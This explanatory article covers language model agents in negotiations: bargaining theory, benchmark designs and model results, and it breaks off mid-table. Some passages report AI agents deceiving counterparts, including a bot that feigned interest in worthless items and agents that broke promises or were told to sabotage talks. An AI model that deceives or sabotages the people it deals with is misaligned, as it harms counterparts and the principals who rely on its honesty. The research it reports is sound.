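# How language model agents behave in negotiations and other long interactions with one another

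## What happens when language models negotiate

A language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and produces what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. An agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal by sending messages, making offers or using software tools. In a negotiation, the agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The other party, called the counterpart, may be another model, a human or a fixed program.

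Companies have begun using language model agents for real negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists several cases. Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and other vendors run purchasing negotiations for Boeing and BP. In Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, employees had copies of its model Claude trade personal belongings on their behalf, without anyone stepping in. One international research competition ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents.

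Game theorists call negotiation a mixed-motive situation because the parties gain by reaching a deal but disagree over how to divide the gain. An agent therefore has two conflicting goals, reaching an agreement and getting good terms.

### How a negotiation runs

The simplest set-up is a sale between two agents. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, ran one with two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model now several generations old. The seller's private instructions were to get the highest possible price and to end the conversation rather than go below a set minimum. The buyer's were to get the lowest possible price and to end the conversation rather than go above a set maximum. In the basic version, neither copy knew the other's limit. At each turn, the agent wrote out its strategy and then sent one of five messages: an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance,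 a rejection, or an end to the conversation. The researchers' program removed the strategy before passing the message to the other agent.

In one run, the seller could go down to $1,000 and the buyer up to $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500. The buyer offered $1,000, then $1,050. The second offer would have given the seller a profit, but the seller asked for $1,200, then $1,100, which the buyer accepted. Another run with the same limits went almost the same way until the seller turned down $1,050 and asked for $1,200. This time the buyer ended the conversation, and the two agents lost a deal that both should have wanted.

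A language model carries nothing over from one turn to the next except the text it is given, so the scaffold (the prompts, memory and program code around the model) has to supply the history every time. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), for example, the prompt at each turn contains the whole dialogue so far, the current offer, and an instruction that depends on the stage of the negotiation. Early on, the instruction is to discuss what matters to the agent, and near the end it is to accept any offer above the agent's limit. An instruction like that partly determines whether the agent agrees, so a study's finding about how readily a model agrees may not reflect the model alone.

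Most experiments also cap the number of rounds, and an agent that runs out of rounds gets whatever it would have had without a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) allows ten rounds. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests adapted from business-school negotiation courses, allows six. With more than two parties, the procedure is more like a committee's. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the parties must settle five issues with four options each. Every round, one party proposes a complete deal, and the first proposal that passes is final. Each party has a private score sheet. One sheet awards 44 points for the party's favourite option on noise controls and 26 for its favourite on workforce transition, but at most 10 on any other issue, so that party can give way on the other three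 issues and lose relatively few points.

### Talk and binding offers

Bergemann and colleagues point out that when agents negotiate in free conversation, it can be unclear whether they have made an offer or reached a deal. For example, a seller's agent might write that it "could probably live with 55", and the buyer's agent might answer "great". A human reader or another model would have to interpret the transcript before anyone could compute what each side gained. To avoid this, the researchers give agents separate software commands for making an offer, accepting or rejecting one, sending a message, and quitting. An agent can say what it likes in a message, but only an accepted offer fixes a price.

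Other tests similarly separate talk from the actions that determine the outcome. In the *TERMS-Bench* test of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), every move consists of a decision, a price and a message, but only the decision and price determine the outcome. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents chat until one of them submits a purchase, which finalises its choice. Liang and Xu let agents send messages alongside formal offers and had another model extract the agreed terms from the conversation. That worked well, but they still found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and older OpenAI model, had entered a price per unit as the total payment.

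What economists call "cheap talk" is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Farrell showed that it can still help firms sort out which of them should enter a market with room for only one, though it cannot coordinate them completely once their interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it should sometimes be believed but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. A buyer's agent that writes "60 is my absolute ceiling" may be reporting its instructions or inventing a limit. The seller's agent cannot check, so it has to judge the claim by whether a buyer with a higher ceiling would have written it too.

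### A sale in numbers

If a seller would accept 40 or more for an item and a buyer would pay up to 70, those figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. These values usually come from each side's alternatives. For example, a dealer may have offered the seller 40. In experiments, researchers assign the values.

Any price between 40 and 70 leaves both parties better off than walking away. The surplus, the total gain from making a deal, is 70 − 40 = 30. The price divides this surplus between the two parties without changing its size. At a price of 60, the seller gains 20 and the buyer gains 10.

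Efficiency is the share of the largest possible surplus that the parties realise together. Sales at 41, 60 and 69 are all 100 per cent efficient, because efficiency does not depend on how the parties divide the surplus. A high rate of agreement does not always mean good bargaining either. If the seller needed at least 70 and the buyer would pay at most 40, any price would hurt at least one of them, and the right outcome would be no deal. Bergemann and colleagues build about a third of their scenarios this way. Zhu and colleagues first test models on such a case and rank only those that reliably walk away.

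Delay can destroy surplus too. Suppose the surplus shrinks by 10 per cent with each round of delay, because the goods spoil or the season is passing. If the parties settle on 60 two rounds late, the surplus falls from 30 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 30 = 24.3. The seller's gain falls from 20 to 16.2 and the buyer's from 10 to 8.1. The seller bears 3.8 of the total loss of 5.7 because it had more to gain.

Liang and Xu measured this loss from delay in a more complicated sale, in which the agents bargained over quantity as well as payment. Each round of delay cut the value of a deal by 10 per cent for both sides. The agents realised about 95 per cent of the possible surplus before counting delay, and about 75 per cent after. They took 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers in theory. A round between two models takes seconds, so the loss doesn't represent money a firm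 would forgo. Liang and Xu treat the discount as a stress test for cases where waiting causes large losses.

### Deals with more than one issue

When price is the only issue, whatever one side gains the other loses. A second issue can let both sides gain. Suppose the figures above assume delivery in a month, and that delivering tomorrow instead would cost the seller an extra 4 but be worth an extra 10 to the buyer.

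| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 60, delivery in a month | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Price 67, delivery tomorrow | 23 | 13 | 36 |

The seller concedes on delivery, the buyer concedes on price, and each gains 3. A change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. When no such change is possible, the deal is on the Pareto frontier. The original sale at 60 realises 30 of a possible 36, or 83 per cent, so it no longer looks fully efficient.

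Negotiation researchers call this exchange of concessions logrolling. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) includes an example without money, from a standard test called Deal or No Deal. Two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first agent values each book at 2 and the hat at 0, the second values each book at 0 and the hat at 6, and both value each ball at 2. If the first agent starts with the hat, one book and one ball, its share is worth 4 to it, and the remaining two books and ball are worth 2 to the second agent. If they then swap the hat for the two books, each has a share worth 8.

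The trade is obvious to anyone who can see both lists of values, but the agents cannot. Telling each other their values would help them find the larger surplus, but it can leave the party that does so with a smaller share. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who would happily trade ten oranges for one apple, and who has good reason to seem less keen. Similarly, if the buyer's agent in the sale reveals that speed is worth 10, the seller's agent may ask 75 for fast delivery. At that price the surplus is still 36, but the buyer gains only 5, half of what the slow deal offered.

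Realistic tests mix several kinds of issue for this reason. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a hiring manager and a candidate negotiate terms such as salary, signing bonus, vacation and start date. Each has a private table of payoffs. They have opposing interests on some issues, want the same thing without knowing it on others, and can trade concessions on the rest.

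### What counts as an even split

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed what became the standard answer to how two parties should divide a surplus. If u₁ and u₂ are what the parties get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ what they get without one, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

For the sale, the product of the two sides' gains is (p − 40) × (70 − p), where p is the price. At a price of 60, the product is 20 × 10 = 200. It peaks at 225 when the price is 55 and each side gains 15. If the deal includes fast delivery, the price that maximizes the product is 62, and each side gains 18.

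Nash set four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and showed that only maximizing the product of the parties' gains meets them all. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If their positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally. Removing options that they would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. The result should also not depend on the units used to measure each party's satisfaction.

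When no money changes hands, the gains need not be equal. In Nash's example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill had kept the ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4. Their sum would have been one point higher, but their product would have been only 56. Nash's method compares products, not sums, because a point for Bill and a point for Jack need not mean the same thing.

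Nash assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. Agents with secret instructions don't fully know each other's preferences, and they often differ in skill. So 55 is useful for judging how even a deal is, but it doesn't predict what two agents will agree on. A principal also wants better than an even deal; the seller, for example, would prefer an agent that got 60.

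*From Chats to Markets* (2026) scores each side's gain as a fraction of the available surplus, multiplies the two fractions, and looks for deals that are near the frontier and have a product of at least 0.20. An even split scores 0.25, the sale at 60 would score 0.22, and a sale at 69 would score 0.03. Few of the models' agreements pass. Claude reached the frontier most often, in 21.2 per cent of cases, and only 8.5 per cent were both efficient and reasonably even.

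Nash's solution leaves out the haggling. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models it as two players taking turns to propose a division. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a player's share by that player's discount factor, d₁ for the one who opens and d₂ for the other. Rational players who know both factors agree at once, and the opener gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), so a player gets more by being more patient. If the seller opens and both factors are 0.9, the price is about 55.8. If the buyer's factor drops to 0.4, the price rises to about 68.1.

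Instructions can make a model more or less patient in roughly this sense. When Deng and colleagues told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, the prices fitted a discount factor of about 0.28. The estimate was 0.59 with instructions to be patient.

### When the parties can break their word

In all these examples, deals are carried out automatically once the parties agree. Nash assumes this in his model, in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. Outside such models, parties often make promises that they have to keep later. A buyer might pay today for goods that the seller promises to ship next week, and the seller might never ship them.

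The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of that gap. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can force the other to keep a promise. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the counterpart cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the counterpart defects. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, giving them 3 each, but cheap talk doesn't change the incentive to defect.

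Wyse and colleagues built a game in which an agent can be tempted to break a promise partway through a task. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares, and each must give up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One holds almost only red chips and the other almost only blue, so on many boards they need each other's chips. In one version, an agent can promise to use its own chips for the other agent's later steps. It can then break the promise and keep the chips, which are worth points at the end. Other versions replace the promise with a contract that the game enforces.

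When the same two players repeat the dilemma, each can respond to a defection in the next round. A player who takes 5 today may get 1 tomorrow, so cooperation can become the selfish choice if future rounds matter enough. This depends on memory. People tend to remember being cheated, but an agent has access to the incident only if its scaffold puts it back into the prompt. Reputation extends the same mechanism to strangers, who can refuse to deal with a known cheat. But as Wyse and colleagues note, people can start and shut down AI agents at will, and an agent that will not exist tomorrow may have no reputation to protect.

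Extended interactions are exchanges of many turns, or repeated encounters, in which earlier behaviour can affect later behaviour. They are worth studying because a model's choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is little evidence of whether it would forgive a defection or keep retaliating for fifty rounds.

### No deal, an unequal deal and active harm

Negotiations between agents can fail in ways that are easy to confuse. In the sale, the mildest failure is that the parties reach no deal, so both keep what they had and forgo a surplus of 30.

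An unequal deal, say at a price of 69, still captures all the available gains. The seller gains 29 and the buyer gains 1, which is more than the buyer would have gained by walking away. Whether the deal is a failure depends on whose interests are considered. The buyer's agent served its principal poorly, while the seller's agent did excellent work for its own, and a regulator might worry if the same people always ended up with the weaker agents.

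Active harm means that one party's action leaves another worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. For example, the seller's agent might take the 60 and ship nothing. Sabotage and carrying out a threat also count. A buyer's agent that mistakenly pays 75 also leaves its principal 5 worse off, but that is active harm only if the seller's agent tricked it.

The usual summary figures do not separate these cases. A deal rate counts both the sale at 69 and the theft as successes, because the parties agreed in both. The sum of the two sides' gains is zero after the theft, since the seller gains 60 and the buyer loses 60, but it is also zero when there is no deal.

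## How researchers measure bargaining and conflict

### A short history

Computer programs negotiated long before language models did. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which Bergemann and colleagues describe, programs bargained over several issues under preset scoring rules and without conversation. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues added conversation in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They paid pairs of people online to divide books, hats and balls, as in the earlier example of logrolling. The full set was worth 10 points to each person, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues and trained a small neural network to imitate them.

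The imitator wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. Against people, it averaged 4.7 points to their 5.8. The researchers then had it practise against a fixed copy of itself, with points as the reward, and simulate how a conversation might continue before choosing what to write. The improved bot beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2, and beat people by 4.6 to 4.2. It came out ahead of people because they scored lower than before, not because its score had risen, as 43 per cent of the negotiations ended without a deal, up from about 24 per cent. The bot also learned to pretend to want items worth nothing to it, so that it could concede them later.

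Five years later, the technology company Meta built CICERO, which plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all of them reveal their moves at once, so anyone can break a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO entered 40 anonymous online games, scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. A language model wrote its messages, but a separate planning program predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's own. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model negotiates by itself.

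The first general tests of ordinary chat models came in 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) had models play roles such as a landlord and a tenant negotiating the rent. At each turn, a model wrote a private note and then a public message. Two copies of GPT-4 agreed in only 28 per cent of games, even by the looser of the study's two definitions of agreement, while two copies of the weaker Claude 2 agreed in 61 per cent. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues) introduced another general platform, NegotiationArena. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tested negotiations among six parties instead of two. The models in these tests are now several generations old, but later studies still use versions of the designs.

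### The main formulas

Suppose that S is the largest surplus any deal could create, and that parties A and B gain u_A and u_B from the deal they reach in round t. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ, a number between 0 and 1. The usual measures are then:

- Deal rate = agreements ÷ negotiations in which a worthwhile deal was possible
- Efficiency = (u_A + u_B) ÷ S
- A's surplus share = u_A ÷ S
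- Discounted efficiency = δ^(t − 1) × (u_A + u_B) ÷ S

In the earlier sale at 60, the seller would accept no less than 40 and the buyer would pay no more than 70. The seller therefore gets 20 of the 30 available, a surplus share of 67 per cent. If the agents settle in the third round and the discount factor δ is 0.9, discounted efficiency is 81 per cent. If they never agree, efficiency and surplus share are both zero.

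Averaged over many negotiations of this kind, an agent's surplus share equals its deal rate multiplied by its average share in the deals that closed. An agent that closes every sale and takes half the surplus scores 50 per cent. One that closes 60 per cent of its sales and takes 80 per cent of the surplus in those deals scores 48 per cent, so the two perform about equally well for their principals.

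When no worthwhile deal exists, the surplus S is zero or negative, so efficiency and surplus share are not meaningful measures. Researchers count those negotiations separately and report how often the agent agreed to a deal anyway.

### What each kind of test can show

In a bilateral test, two agents bargain over a price or a handful of issues. Researchers assign each side's limits, hide them from the other side, and can run thousands of sales, so they can compute every formula above exactly. PieArena, the set of business-school cases mentioned earlier, is a bilateral test. But the agent receives its principal's preferences as a list of numbers, so the test can't show whether it would have found out what a real principal wanted. With only two parties, the test also can't show how agents form or join coalitions.

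Multi-party tests add coalitions and vetoes, and still give each party a numerical score. However, an individual agent's contribution is harder to isolate, because any one member's mistakes can make a group of six fail.

Games like Diplomacy last much longer. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Researchers can compare each promise with the move that followed, so these games are useful for studying trust and betrayal. But only one player can win outright, and breaking a promise is often good play, so a model that betrays an ally may simply have understood the rules. Winning depends on tactics as well as negotiation, and samples tend to be small because the games are long.

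In a wargame, models play rival governments in a fictional crisis, as in Kenneth Payne's simulations of nuclear confrontations. Each turn, the models choose from actions that range from talks to armed attack. Researchers control the crisis and can record how severe the chosen actions become. But there is no agreed best move, so they cannot calculate how far a model fell short of the best result, as they can for a sale. The available actions also affect the result, since a model can only de-escalate if the game offers a way to do so. And a model that launches missiles in a scenario it treats as fiction may act differently when it controls something real.

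Field trials use real goods and real principals. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for example, employees were bound by the trades their agents made. Such trials give the best evidence on whether people are happy with the results, but researchers cannot say how much surplus the agents missed, because nobody knows the lowest price at which an employee would have sold a bicycle. Researchers also cannot repeat the same sale a hundred times, since the goods have already changed hands.

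### Scoreable games

Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted their six-party test from an exercise for teaching people to negotiate. One party proposes a large project, such as an airport, and a second provides the budget. The other four might benefit from the project, want restrictions on it, or oppose it. All six have to settle five issues, such as funding and location, with three to five options each, which gives 720 possible deals.

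Each party secretly assigns a score to every option, and its score for a deal is the sum of its scores for the five options chosen, up to 100. Each party also has a secret minimum score for accepting a deal. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the proposer and the funder, who both have a veto. In the base game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties.

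The proposer opens with its favourite deal. The agents then take 24 turns in random order, each seeing only the last six messages. Each turn, an agent reasons in a private scratchpad, publishes an answer that supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one, and writes itself a private plan. After the last turn, the proposer names a final deal. A program checks this deal against the score sheets, without a vote by the other agents, so success depends on whether the proposer has worked out what the others need.

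The researchers change the agents' motives through instructions, and no agent knows the others' motives. They tell cooperative agents that any deal above their threshold is better than none, and ask them to accommodate the others. They tell a greedy agent to get as high a score as it can while still aiming for a deal. A saboteur scores more if the talks fail than from any deal, and the researchers tell it to isolate one party by promoting deals that party would oppose but others might support. They name the victim in one version and let the saboteur pick one in another.

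Six cooperative copies of GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81 per cent of games, and one that satisfied everybody in 33 per cent. GPT-3.5 agents reached a passing deal in only 20 per cent. Part of the difference came from arithmetic, as 19 per cent of the deals that GPT-3.5 agents proposed fell below their own thresholds, compared with 1.4 per cent for GPT-4. One greedy agent among the GPT-4 copies cut the success rate to 57 per cent, or to 27 per cent if it was the proposer. A saboteur cut it to about 60 per cent. Raising the thresholds until only 17 possible deals could pass cut the cooperative group's success rate to 30 per cent, so researchers can make the test harder as models improve.

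### What the reproduction found

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the experiments with 14 models, most of them small. They asked whether the test compares models fairly, and concluded that it does not, because a game that is hard for one model can be easy for another. Their table of passing deals, which takes the GPT-4 figures from the original study, includes these results:

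| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small beats Qwen on Game 2 but fails every time on Game 3, where Qwen does well. A developer could honestly call either model the better negotiator by choosing which game to report.

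The prompt also affects the results. The original study tried several sets of reasoning steps, such as guessing the other parties' preferences or planning ahead, and compared all the models using the set that worked best for GPT-4. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four steps. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent and was highest with all four steps removed. Qwen's stayed between 80 and 95 per cent. Qwen did better with every combination, by 20 to 85 percentage points.

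The researchers also checked whether deals were fair to every party. A group can raise its total score by sacrificing one member, so they tracked the lowest score of any party and the product of all the scores. Both measures mostly rose and fell with the total, which suggests that the models were not reaching deals at one party's expense.

All five of the original games concern construction projects, so success on them may be weak evidence of success in other kinds of negotiation. The ten new games that the reproduction generated with the original prompt were also all about construction projects. When the researchers removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, they got more varied settings, including a military budget and the planning of a conference.

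Some apparent misbehaviour came from the program that relayed the models' messages. The original study reported that GPT-3.5 agents leaked their secret scores at a rate of 25 per cent. In the reproduction, most leaks happened when a model left out the markers around its public answer and the program sent its private notes to everyone. These leaks were formatting mistakes, not evidence of poor judgement about what to disclose.

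A high success rate on this test is weak evidence that a model can negotiate, because a simple program that the researchers wrote as a baseline also does well. The program takes the previous deal and changes one issue after another, in random order, until the deal meets its own party's threshold. It does not talk or try to guess what the other parties want. On the base game, it reached a passing deal 63 per cent of the time and a unanimous one 47 per cent of the time, beating GPT-4 on unanimous deals. On Game 1, it beat GPT-4 on both measures.

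The findings about motives replicated better. Greedy agents again got higher scores, and a saboteur's named victim again did worse. The damage to the group was less consistent. Adding one greedy environmental party lowered GPT-4's success rate in the original study, but in the replication, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 55 to 80 per cent. With 20 games in each condition, the rise was from 11 successes to 16, which could easily be chance.

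### Bargaining against a program with known rules

When two models reach a bad deal, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to it. The TERMS-Bench test mentioned earlier, from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by replacing one model with a program whose rules the researchers know completely.

Before each sale, the program draws a reservation value, a level of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees none of these. The program never accepts a price beyond its limit. For prices within the limit, the chance that it accepts rises with how good the offer is, how urgent the sale is and how close the deadline is. Otherwise it can make a counteroffer, which moves some fraction λ of the way from its last price towards its limit:

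new price = last price − λ × (last price − limit) + random noise

If the program is a seller with a limit of 40, a last asking price of 60, and a λ of 0.25, its next asking price is about 55. Urgency makes λ larger and an aggressive stance makes it smaller. Another language model, GPT-5.2, words the decision but cannot change it.

Because the researchers know all this, they can calculate the best way to bargain against the program. In the final round, an offer is worth the gain it would bring multiplied by the chance that the program accepts it. The worth of the best such offer is the value of reaching the final round. The researchers use that value to work out whether to settle in the round before, and repeat the calculation back to the first round. The agent's shortfall is the difference between its result and that of this best policy.

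Each agent played 1,800 sales, a third of which had no possible deal. It was the buyer in half of them and the seller in the other half, and the researchers also balanced who opened. All agents faced the same limits, moods and random draws. Here are the results for the 13 models, which were mostly leading systems in the spring of 2026, with a simple program at the bottom for comparison:

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share | Result relative to the best policy |
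|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 59.7% | 66.7% |
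| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Program that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 42.7% |

Deal rate no longer separates the models, since all but GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals. Doubao and the simple program, which moves 30 per cent of the way to its limit with every offer, tied for the highest rate. Doubao took 52 per cent of the surplus and the program 39 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 closed fewer deals than most but took the largest share of the surplus, 72 per cent, in those it did close. The models were also good at recognising when no deal was possible. Only one of the 13 ever made a sale in such a case, at a rate of one in 600.

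To find out where the remaining shortfall comes from, Zhang and colleagues reran sales while giving the agent extra information. First they told it the exact probability of each possible limit, urgency and stance, given the conversation so far. Then they told it the true values. For Claude Opus 4.7, the probabilities closed only 1 per cent of the gap. The true values closed the rest and took the model slightly past the calculated best policy, which uses rounded values. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore loses value mostly because it has to act under uncertainty. For GPT-4o-mini, 98 per cent of the gap remained even with the true values, so most of its shortfall comes from bargaining badly.

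The program's tone also affected the results. In some versions its messages hint at its real stance, and in others they reveal little. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus when the messages contained hints, by about 1 to 6 percentage points. According to the researchers, friendly messages led the models to concede too much, and pressure made them brittle.

A second version of the test used price histories for 831 Amazon products, and the ranking of models stayed almost the same. In another version, agents traded repeatedly with a running cash balance and fixed costs. The five strongest models stayed solvent in every session, but GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of them because small errors added up.

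The results depend on the program's rules, which are the researchers' assumptions about how a bargainer behaves. A score of 76 per cent therefore means 76 per cent of the best possible result against this program. Only prices and decisions count, so an agent gets no credit for a persuasive argument. Because the program's rules are set, the design also cannot show what happens when two models adapt to each other.

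### Which model would people choose to send?

Empirical meta-game analysis also uses games between models, but researchers use the results to work out which model each principal would still want to send to a negotiation once the other principals were choosing their models too.

Researchers first run many negotiations between every pair of models and record the average payoffs. For example, suppose there are two models, Soft and Tough, and a surplus of 30 to divide. The first number in each cell is the row player's average gain.

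| | Counterpart sends Soft | Counterpart sends Tough |
|---|---|---|
| Send Soft | 15, 15 | 8, 20 |
| Send Tough | 20, 8 | 5, 5 |

Two Tough agents often fail to agree, so they get only 5 each. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody would gain by switching alone. If everyone sends Soft, a principal who switches to Tough gets 20 instead of 15, so this is not an equilibrium. That gain of 5 is called regret. If everyone sends Tough, a principal who switches to Soft gets 8 instead of 5, so this is not an equilibrium either. This example has an equilibrium when three eighths of principals send Soft and five eighths send Tough, because the two models then do equally well. Each principal gets about 10.6 on average, well below the 15 they would get if all of them sent Soft.

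An ordinary league table can mislead here. If each model plays once against Soft and once against Tough, Tough averages 12.5 and Soft 11.5. Adding a second model that plays exactly like Tough reverses the order, with Soft at 10.3 and Tough at 10, even though neither original model has changed. The copy doesn't change the equilibrium, except that the two identical models split Tough's share.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, applied the method to nine language model variants and several simpler programs that divided a set of items. They measured regret, total gains, and envy (whether either party would have preferred the other's items). They also resampled their recorded games to see how much chance might have affected the equilibrium. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of total gains and fairness and were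 the hardest to exploit. A rigid "Tough" strategy exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes the same approach for repeated pricing, where the choice is between strategies for setting prices against a rival.

The results hold only for the models in the table. Adding a new model can change the equilibrium, and real principals may not know the payoffs well enough to choose as the theory assumes.

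*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) illustrates how much an agent's score can depend on its opponents. It describes an agent built for *GLEE* (2024), a set of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games that agents play in ordinary language. The developers used records of 77,467 past games to fit the agent's play to typical opponents, and compared it with a version that followed only the theoretical equilibrium of the game. In simulated bargaining, the equilibrium version ranked about 25 percentile points lower, though the gap was only 5 to 8 points when the simulation kept opponents closer to their recorded behaviour. Perfectly rational play can score badly against opponents who are not perfectly rational, so a high score may partly reflect a good fit with the other players.

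### Controls a sound study needs

Researchers should swap roles and opening moves between the agents, because the first offer can pull the final price towards it and the wording of a scenario may favour one side. Davidson and colleagues had every model play both sides and both starting positions, and averaged the results. If one model were always the seller, researchers could mistake the advantage of an easier role for negotiating skill.

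A study also needs cross-play, in which different models play each other. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, used only self-play in three games, including the division of items. Self-play can show whether two copies of a model find an efficient deal, but not whether the model would take advantage of a weaker one, since a model's average gain against itself over swapped roles is always half the total. Good results in self-play also may not carry over to games with unfamiliar players. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier program that learned Diplomacy without messages by playing itself. It was superhuman in the two-player version but did poorly in games with several people, because it had not learned how human allies expect each other to behave. Cross-play among many models takes a lot of games. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* used more than 5,000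 with over 30 models.

Researchers need to repeat each game because a model can respond differently to the same situation. With 20 games and a true success rate of 55 per cent, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, and halving it takes four times as many games. The 1,800 sales per model in TERMS-Bench reduce the margin on the surplus share to about 1.5 points. Repeating one prompt does not show how much the results depend on its wording, so a study should vary the wording as well.

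Researchers should fix and report the exact version and settings of each model. Hakimov and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 32.3 out of 100 on the English item-division game with its reasoning mode off and 87.9 with it on, so a result for "GPT-5" means little without that detail. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware may also affect its results. In the reproduction, a compressed copy of the open model Mixtral reached a passing deal in 30 per cent of scoreable games, against 65 per cent for Mixtral in the original study. The reproduction also corrected errors in the scoring code, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from compression.

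Finally, researchers need something to compare scores with. Simple programs provide a floor. Without the 30 per cent conceder, for example, a deal rate of 99.9 per cent would look impressive. A theoretical optimum provides a ceiling. Human results are also a useful comparison if people played under the same conditions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gave 216 people, several language models and a set of statistical programs identical starting goods and preferences in a new trading game, so that differences in the results came from the players. Because averages can hide differences in how players reached their results, *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared the timing and rigidity of concessions by people and by four models.

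## The view that capable models reach deals that benefit both sides

Bargaining well takes skills that improve as models improve. An agent has to add up its gains correctly, refuse terms below its principal's limit, work out what the other side wants, and keep looking when the first offer fails. Optimists argue that a better model therefore helps the other party as well as its own principal, because it finds more surplus and, since either side can walk away, a deal should close only if both gain from it. Liang and Xu summarize their version as "capability creates value, patience divides it". On this view, the main danger is a weak agent that misses good deals or signs bad ones, and the remedy is a better model.

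### Better models and better contracts

Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiments test this view most directly, because they compare stronger and weaker models in the same sale. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 40 units or 80, while the seller thinks both equally likely. The two sides negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, because ordering too little loses sales and ordering too much leaves unsold stock.

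The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations in all. In the main set of 2,160, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with copies of themselves:

| Models | Deal rate | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
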